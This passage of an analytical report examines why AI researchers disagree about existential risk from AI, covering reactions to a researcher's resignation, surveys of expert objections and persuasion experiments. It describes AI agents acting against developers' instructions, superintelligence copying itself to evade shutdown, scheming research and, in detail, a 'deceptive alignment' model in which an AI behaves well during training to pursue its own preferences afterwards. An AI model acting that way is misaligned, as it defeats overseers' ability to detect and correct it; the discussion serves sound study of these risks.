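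If Coxon is right, some of the people with the most influence over AI understate their worries in public. His account is first-hand, but it comes from one person and does not show why they do it. An executive might speak carefully to avoid ridicule, or to avoid frightening customers and attracting regulators.

Several colleagues then backed Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) collects these replies and uses the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's term for them, a "preference cascade", in which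 people reveal private opinions once they see others doing so.

The speed of the replies fits that description, but other facts fit it less well. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast. The heads of AI companies had given similar warnings for years, so some of these opinions were never private. Recent incidents involving AI agents could also have led several people to speak in the same week without waiting for one another.

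Other people attacked Coxon. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op", and that the researcher Parker Thayer saw it as the start of a public-relations campaign to win support for regulation. Thayer noted that accounts warning of AI doom had spread the posts within minutes, and that the accounts' funders overlapped with investors in Anthropic.

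An accusation of bad faith challenges a person's honesty, which is different from ridiculing him or rebutting the argument for existential risk. If Coxon had been part of a campaign, his testimony about what insiders believe would be less trustworthy, but AI would be no less dangerous. The evidence for the accusation is also weak. As paddo points out, the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the posts, which suggests an arranged release, but many people who leave a company with a message arrange one. Coxon also left before his first Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up a financial stake in the company's success.

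Marcus responded two days after the resignation with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), addressed to a television presenter who had interviewed Coxon. He dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in the subtitle and writes that people he calls "Doomers" know nothing about how war works. He also raises objections that do not depend on this language. He argues that nobody has explained in convincing detail how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone, that a decade of warnings has mainly helped AI companies raise money, and that the safety research funded by worried donors has not solved the core problem.

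Marcus also defends Coxon's character. He calls it absurd to describe someone who spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI as an entry-level employee, and he objects to false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He values Coxon's posts as evidence of what people at the companies think. Marcus discusses the subject at length, although the headline could suggest that he considers it beneath discussion.

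People could disagree without scorn. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security specialists answered Coxon by arguing that the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. Jokes do not always express contempt either. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared Hubinger's estimate to an American football team's chances of reaching the playoffs, which made light of the subject but also gave readers a sense of the number.

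The reaction to Coxon is a poor guide to what would happen to Ruth. Hubinger works for a company whose leaders openly discuss catastrophe, so agreeing with Coxon may have done little harm to his standing among his colleagues. Ruth's tenure committee might be less sympathetic.

### Reports from academia

The most detailed account of reputational risk among academics is *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety while studying in Tübingen, Germany, mostly with doctoral students, at talks, group meetings and poster sessions. He writes that academics knew others often saw the field as "not serious" or "too abstract", and thought that working on it could make it harder to publish and to win their colleagues' respect. When he took that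 fear away by describing ways to combine safety work with an academic career, this reassurance was often what they cared about most.

Hobbhahn also found that people were less likely to take him seriously if he began with existential risk, because they suspected that he wanted attention or did not do serious research. But most were more open than he had expected, and he met curiosity far more often than instant dismissal. Professors and postdoctoral researchers dismissed the subject most readily, though he warns that he spoke to only a handful of them. He suggests that their status depended on their existing fields, that he was junior to them, or that years of broken promises had made them sceptical of any claim about powerful AI. The last explanation involves doubt about the claims rather than fear for one's reputation.

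These are one advocate's impressions, published in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. He did not count answers, and people who stop at a poster on AI safety are probably more interested than those who walk past. Some may also have mentioned career risk as a polite way to decline. His account is good evidence that some young researchers expected a penalty, but not of how many did or whether anyone suffered one.

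Two professors describe similar attitudes in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer. David Krueger, co-author of the 2020 research agenda on human existential safety, says that most academics regarded researchers concerned with existential risk as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares the attitude to the suspicion people have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". By 2025, according to the article, safety had become what Saphra called a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to one training programme for safety researchers had grown about twentyfold in three years.

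A student who chooses safety research today probably risks much less damage to their reputation than one who chose it in 2016. The remaining risk may come from talking about extinction, since a student can study how language models work without mentioning it.

The claim that ridicule silences researchers rests on conversations, recollections and Coxon's posts. Surveys have measured how worried researchers are, but a worried researcher who says nothing may be afraid, busy or not interested enough to bring it up. A list experiment, a method for asking about opinions that people prefer to hide, could estimate how many researchers deliberately keep quiet about their worry. Half the researchers in a random sample would see four harmless statements and say how many were true of them, without saying which. The other half would see the same four and a fifth: "I worry about extinction from AI but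 avoid saying so at work." If the averages were 1.8 and 2.1, the difference of 0.3 would imply that the fifth statement was true of about 30 percent of the second group.

### Contempt for sceptics and pressure to agree

People who worry about AI can also dismiss their opponents' views as not worth discussing. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubt about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for its root causes and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. One of the paper's keywords is "AI Risk Denialism". "Denialism" usually means rejecting overwhelming evidence, as with climate change, whereas experts disagree widely about AI risk. Explaining why sceptics doubt the risk does not show that they are wrong, and a student who hears a sceptical professor called a denialist learns little about the professor's argument.

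Social and financial ties could also discourage disagreement within AI safety circles. Transformer reports that many researchers live, work and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that donors linked to effective altruism supply much of the funding. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a leading place to discuss alignment, people must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Someone who came to doubt the risk might have to disappoint a funder, an employer and several close friends.

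A Transformer article quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper warns of groupthink because a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected powerful AI soon, had written most of the studies that report such behaviour. It compares this work to 1970s research on teaching language to apes, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors to AI safety, so it had little to gain from publishing this criticism. Close ties and shared funding make pressure to agree likely, but neither the article nor the passage it quotes measures how many people have hidden their doubts.

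Pressure to agree could distort survey results even when answers are confidential. A researcher who stays silent to avoid ridicule can still answer a confidential survey honestly, but someone who has spent years among people who share one view may sincerely come to hold it. This matters most for small, selected groups, such as the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, many of whom had attended effective altruism meetings. It matters less for the AI Impacts surveys, in which few respondents had thought a great deal about the subject. Ridicule could still have affected their answers if years of hearing colleagues' jokes had changed their views as well as keeping them quiet.

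## The reasons researchers give for doubt

Researchers who doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence often give the same few reasons. Field used a language model to extract these objections from transcripts of 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had presented the standard arguments to AI experts. Field then turned the nine most common objections into statements for the 111 experts in the survey to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the results for six of the statements, with each group's average rating.

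| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
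| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. None of the objections had majority support. Every figure for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, and every figure for industry is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the group averages rest on only about seven and fourteen people.

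### The tool view and the agent view

The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers were more likely to hold the agent view, and people who held the tool view knew fewer terms from the safety literature.

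These clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). Many people mixed the two views. Since 42 percent thought AGI too distant to worry about and 77 percent wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19 percent (42 + 77 − 100) must have agreed with both. They may expect AI far less capable than AGI to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

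Experts who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build AGI. The survey can't show which opinion came first. Some people may want AGI soon because they think it will be easy to control. For others, the desire for AGI may come first and lead them to believe this, in which case refuting the objection would do little to change their minds.

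### Advanced AI is too far away

This objection assumes that AGI is decades away and that research on its dangers can wait until it is closer.

Surveys of experts have mostly supported the first assumption. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar date from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast for the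 year of agreement was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

Even these forecasts imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 (80 percent times 25 percent). A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 and finishes in 2032 would be only seven years past the degree in 2039.

Other forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR, an organisation that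 evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The two groups were forecasting different milestones. An AI system could replace AI researchers before it could replace accountants and lawyers, and the institute's panel also had to allow for the time its own members might take to agree. Those differences may explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but probably not all of it.

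Past forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, which supports earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a March 2025 article, Todd had argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many critics thought Todd had fallen for company hype, but the article's predictions for the end of 2026 also proved too slow.

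In another example, the institute asked experts in its own survey to predict the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expected faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75 percent. The group's forecast for 2027 could be too early again. Experts who underestimated progress over the past 18 months could also be right about 2050 if the last steps to AGI are the hardest. But researchers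 can no longer safely assume that AGI is decades away.

The assumption that research can wait has held up better. Only 27 percent of the experts in Field's survey agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. If AGI needs new methods, some of the safety work on today's models may be useless, just as safety rules for the chess programs of 1990 would have done little to make chatbots safe. The best reply is that nobody knows how long the necessary work will take. If it takes fifteen years, and AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within thirteen, then even people who start now have at least a one-in-five chance of finishing too late, and waiting raises that chance.

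### Future AI will be a tool without goals

One objection is that AI will not seek power because it will not have any goals. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

The argument for existential risk requires AI systems to have goals only in the sense that a satnav does. A satnav doesn't want to reach the airport, but it plans a route there and plans another when the driver misses a turning. An expert could agree with Field's statement because the airport is the driver's goal and not the satnav's own. The same expert could still accept every premise of the argument, since a system can do great harm in pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

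The tool view is more interesting as a prediction about what people will build. If developers made only systems that answer questions and suggest plans, people would still carry out the plans themselves and could refuse bad ones. However, AI companies now sell agents that browse, write software and make purchases with little supervision. Customers have an obvious reason to want these agents, which do the work instead of only advising on it.

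In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubts that neural networks will be literal optimisers, which choose every action to maximise a single quantity. But he thinks they will probably have "drives", much as people have hunger and curiosity, and that these could lead them to make and follow long-term plans.

Reports in 2026 described AI agents acting against their developers' instructions. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, by the science writer Philip Ball (2026), discusses one such case at OpenAI. These reports count against both the simple tool view and the belief that people will always be in control, but they do not show that the agents wanted power. An agent can break a rule because the rule prevents it from completing its task, and a defender of the tool view can call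 that a faulty tool. The disagreement is then about how far a faulty tool might go, which is close to the question Thorstad raises about instrumental convergence.

### People can always turn it off

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was asked about AI causing human extinction. He replied by asking whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats the off switch as one of several "checkpoints" at which people could prevent a disaster. For a disaster to happen, people would also have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and give the AI access to weapons. On this argument, stopping at any one checkpoint would be enough.

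Swoboda and colleagues think most of these chances would come too late. They define a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every domain, so it would expect people to try to switch it off. It could copy itself to other computers, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. They see more promise in not building it, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate in not building it. They note that when an open letter asked laboratories to pause for six months in 2023, none did.

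Part of this reply is true by definition, since a system that can outwit anybody can outwit the person trying to switch it off. A sceptic can fairly ask why we should expect such a system to exist. But the point about dependence also applies to systems that are not superintelligent. A bank whose payment system starts to malfunction on the last Friday before Christmas can't simply switch it off, even though nothing in the system is designed to resist.

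The word "always" in Field's statement also sets a high standard. If people noticed and stopped 95 percent of dangerous systems, and each case were independent, the chance that they would stop all of the first twenty would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. A 95 percent success rate would be excellent for most kinds of accident, but not for one from which nobody recovers.

According to Ball, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes a more reassuring view of the incident at OpenAI. She argues that the company lacked proper security, and that the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is a good reason not to describe the model as unstoppable, but it also shows that an off switch is useful only when somebody is watching and knows what to look for.

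Mitchell's explanation resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, malice and poor regulation. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision about AI counts as a human failing, the first claim is true of any technology and tells us nothing useful about AI. People may also need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because better security at OpenAI would help whether one blames the company or the model.

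### The case is speculation without evidence

After reading a passage about AI, several experts told Field that the case for existential risk lacks evidence, though Field did not ask how many experts think so. One complained that writers who make this case "extrapolate naively from a graph". The respondent added that, by the same logic, transistors would eventually become smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which current physics breaks down.

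Researchers who raise this objection assume that they should act on a danger only when they have evidence of it from real systems, and they argue that the case for existential risk rests instead on thought experiments and extrapolated trends. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds that two prominent predictions of disaster, *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, rely on the same old argument from I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom, in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals.

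Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022) describes two approaches to the risks of machine learning and explains why competent researchers can disagree about whether this chain is evidence at all.

| | Engineering approach | Philosophy approach |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence | Problems in existing or past systems, including minor ones that are likely to get worse | Thought experiments about very advanced systems, even if they are implausible for current ones |
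| Why misaligned objectives matter | Cases such as Facebook's recommender system | Conceptual arguments such as those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| Self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions | An important problem | Probably a temporary problem that more data will fix |

Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side, and thought that the typical machine learning researcher had almost no sympathy for the philosophy approach. He came to believe that researchers greatly underrate that approach, based on evidence that engineers should accept. Machine learning systems have repeatedly gained new kinds of ability as they grew, which suggests that future systems will differ in kind from current ones. A researcher who looks only at current failures will miss any that appear later.

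Steinhardt's example of such a change is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago from layers of uranium. The pile would do nothing at 56 layers, but at 57, if left unsupervised, it would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. An observer without a theory would have had no reason to worry after watching the first 56 layers go on. Fermi knew where the threshold lay because he understood the physics and measured the pile as it grew, and he had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. Steinhardt points out that AI researchers have no comparable theory, measurements or means of control.

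He looks most closely at a thought experiment called "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave differently afterwards. Suppose that training lasts 10 steps and use lasts 1,000. At each step the model can do what its developers reward, which it values at 0, or what it prefers, which it values at 1. If it does what it prefers during training, the developers' next update removes the preference. The model also discounts future rewards, so a reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1.

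A model that does what it prefers at once gets 1 and then nothing. One that waits gets nothing for 10 steps, and then

γ<sup>10</sup> + γ<sup>11</sup> + … + γ<sup>1009</sup>.

If γ is 0.99, this is about 90, so waiting is far better. If γ is 0.5, it is about 0.002, so the model does better by misbehaving at once, and the developers catch it. A model that gives enough weight to the future would therefore look perfectly well behaved in training, whatever its preferences.

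Steinhardt at first found this story "pretty crazy", and still doubts that events will follow it exactly. It isn't clear why training would produce a model that maximises anything. A model that shares its developers' aims would do equally well in training, so the training score doesn't favour the deceptive one. Complicated stories about the future are also almost always wrong. But these doubts do not show that a model will be safe, and Steinhardt drew ideas for ordinary experiments from the story. One was to check how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right. Another was to look for cases in which larger models behave worse in unfamiliar conditions, although the evidence at the time suggested that they behaved better.

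Used this way, a thought experiment is a source of hypotheses, and a researcher can work on it without believing it. Steinhardt's main criticism of the philosophy approach is that it undervalues data from real systems. He thinks findings about current systems often apply to later ones.

The objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research is some evidence for the first link in El Louadi's chain, although a doubling of speed is far from an explosion. The *Singapore Consensus* cites existing systems that undermined human control in certain scenarios. Sceptics can still question the strength of this evidence, arguing that the scenarios are artificial or that none of it comes close to showing a risk of extinction, but they have to read it to do so.

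Engineers usually prepare for disasters they have not yet seen. They use theory and data from smaller floods to design dams for floods larger than any on record. AI lacks an equally good theory, which is a reason to distrust anyone's precise probability of extinction, including 99 percent or zero.

### Talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some experts who take the subject seriously share the concern. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one participant said that the vivid stories in Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't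 mean it is the greatest risk.

Unlike the others, this objection does not imply that the risk is small, because a warning can be correct and still draw attention away from something more urgent. It depends on the empirical claim that present harms such as biased software and fraud receive less attention than they would if people talked less about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits.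 The fourth, a control group, read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

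| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
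| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance would make three or four of them look true even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values allow for this.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is little sign that they reduced concern about immediate harms. In every group, including the control group, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The one sign of reduced concern came from the second study, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This drop fits the distraction hypothesis but narrowly missed statistical significance, and the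 larger third study did not replicate it. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

The title of the paper is still broader than its findings. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, whereas real coverage goes on for years. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time for new laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not settle whether distraction affects funding, regulation and whose expertise counts. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented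 harms less visible.

The evidence about institutions is much weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. These facts show that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received otherwise. The veto example is also out of date, because California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which deals with catastrophic risk.

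No experiment has tested whether talk of extinction changes what researchers work on. In the London survey of 2024, many more researchers named misuse or misinformation as their greatest worry than named existential risk, so they had not stopped worrying about present harms. But an individual researcher can still face a trade-off. If Ruth moves half her group from speech recognition to shutdown experiments, people with strong accents will wait longer for software that understands them. Whether that is a distraction or a sensible choice depends on how large she thinks each problem is, so she still has to weigh the other objections.

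### The charge that the industry imposed the story

Some critics suspect that the distraction is convenient for AI companies. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Ball expanded on this criticism in two articles after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

Second, Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity. Technology companies took advantage of a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and of a political culture in which people find it hard to question scientists. They promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and the danger of AI became further proof of those men's genius. They also presented technical progress as inevitable. Journalists then assumed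 the people who build AI must know best, and barely asked where their claims came from.

Ball thinks that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, were sincere in their warnings, but he argues that their claims help the industry anyway. Alarm can work as advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and it can hide present harms such as fraud, deepfakes and breaches of copyright. The language also shifts the blame, because when reports describe a model as having "gone rogue", readers think about the model and forget the company that failed to secure it.

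Much of this charge is fair. Journalists ought to ask how Hubinger arrived at his figure, and a company should answer for what its systems do. But the charge better explains why people hear the claim so often than why anyone believes it. Turing and Wiener wrote about the idea before the industry existed, and Ball himself notes that Bostrom's book appeared in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. If the industry had persuaded its own workforce, we might also expect its engineers to be the most worried. In Field's survey, they were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks overstated, although that result rests on about fourteen people, too few to settle the matter.

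The commercial motive is also unclear. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulation. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was growing, but they think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both increases.

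A company that profits from a warning may still be right. If an oil company exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power to protect its sales, we would check its claims with extra care, but we would still have to examine the reactors. Ball's point about responsibility fits the case for existential risk better than he suggests. Coxon complained that two companies were gambling with other people's lives, and that complaint becomes more serious if their systems are more dangerous.

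## Whether reading or hearing the arguments changes minds

People who work on AI safety often think their colleagues are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Field suggests that some scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises". If so, researchers who know the safety literature should worry more than those who don't, and researchers who learn the arguments should become more worried. Some evidence supports both predictions, but it comes mostly from small or unusual groups, and the people who changed their minds most were rarely experts.

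### Familiarity and worry

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10 percent replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows seven of the eight terms.

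| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human aims | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading agents to seek the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI doing what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
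| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how many variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |

The paper's abstract understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The 21 percent it reports is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the name.

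People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Almost everyone who trains a neural network uses some form of empirical risk minimisation, yet 43 percent of these experts barely recognised the term. Similarly, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, but 63 percent knew that term by name at most. At least 14 percent (51 + 63 − 100) must therefore belong to both groups.

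Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05. In the paper's conclusion, Field calls the relationship between familiarity and concern strong, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of −0.23.

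A comparison involving scalable oversight looks stronger. Of the experts who knew that term at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the 15 percent is only about four of 26 people.

The safety researchers could have produced most of the −0.23 on their own. They made up 9 percent of the sample, and their average rating for the statement that risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for academics and engineers. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.2. These two averages are guesses, but they fit the overall figures. Even if familiarity made no difference within either group, the correlation across the whole sample would be about

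−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2.3 × 1.76) ÷ (1.35 × 1.19) ≈ −0.2.

The first two numbers are the shares of the two groups, the next two are the gaps between their averages, and the last two are the standard deviations of familiarity (also a guess) and of opinion. The correlation among academics alone would show whether familiarity matters outside the safety field.

Worry may also lead people to learn the arguments. If Ruth, the speech-recognition researcher, became alarmed after talking to a friend, she would probably read about the subject and learn what instrumental convergence means. A survey taken afterwards would count her as both informed and worried, although the worry came first.

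Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning. People tend to know the terms of their own speciality best, so these differences in knowledge are not reliable evidence that ignorance of AI safety explains doubt or, as sceptics could argue, that ignorance of machine learning explains worry.

Earlier interviews found a weaker link between familiarity and agreement. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, spoke to 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. Nearly two-thirds of those who had already heard of AI alignment called it valid, compared with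 a little over half of those who had not. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a group this small.

A researcher's field seemed to matter at least as much. About 31 percent of reinforcement learning researchers never accepted the argument, compared with 62 percent of computer vision researchers, though each group had only about 15 people. Reinforcement learning trains systems by rewarding them, so its researchers often see a system exploit a badly chosen reward. They may find the argument plausible because of their own experiments, whether or not they have read about AI safety.

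### A few minutes of reading

Unlike a correlation, an experiment can show whether the arguments cause worry. Field asked experts for their opinions before and after they read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were Stuart Russell's summary of the fear of misaligned AI, an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" on the dangers of several new technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario of the near future. The fourth, a *Wired* article about blocking the malicious use of AI, served as a control because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

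Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but it did not clearly change their opinions more than the other passages did.

With about 22 readers per passage (87 people in four groups), the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference must be about

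2.8 × √(2 ÷ 21.75) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the threshold, and 0.84, from the 80 percent chance. Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the difference would have to be about one point on the five-point scale. That would happen, for example, if one passage moved its average reader from "neutral" to "disagree" and another had no effect.

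Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes the test more sensitive. If the two answers correlated at 0.8, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.64 points. That is still more than twice the effect that headlines about existential risk had in Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments, which used a scale of the same length.

Field interprets the lack of change in participants' views as evidence that experts hold "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews", but a null result from such a small experiment can't support that. The interpretation also fits poorly with the claim that sceptics are merely unfamiliar with the literature, because people whose doubts come from unfamiliarity should be fairly easy to persuade. A defender of that claim could reply that a passage lasting less than five minutes can't make someone familiar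 with the literature.

### Liking a text and being changed by it

Researchers may need different texts. Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested this in a 2022 pilot study with about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated several introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 for how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

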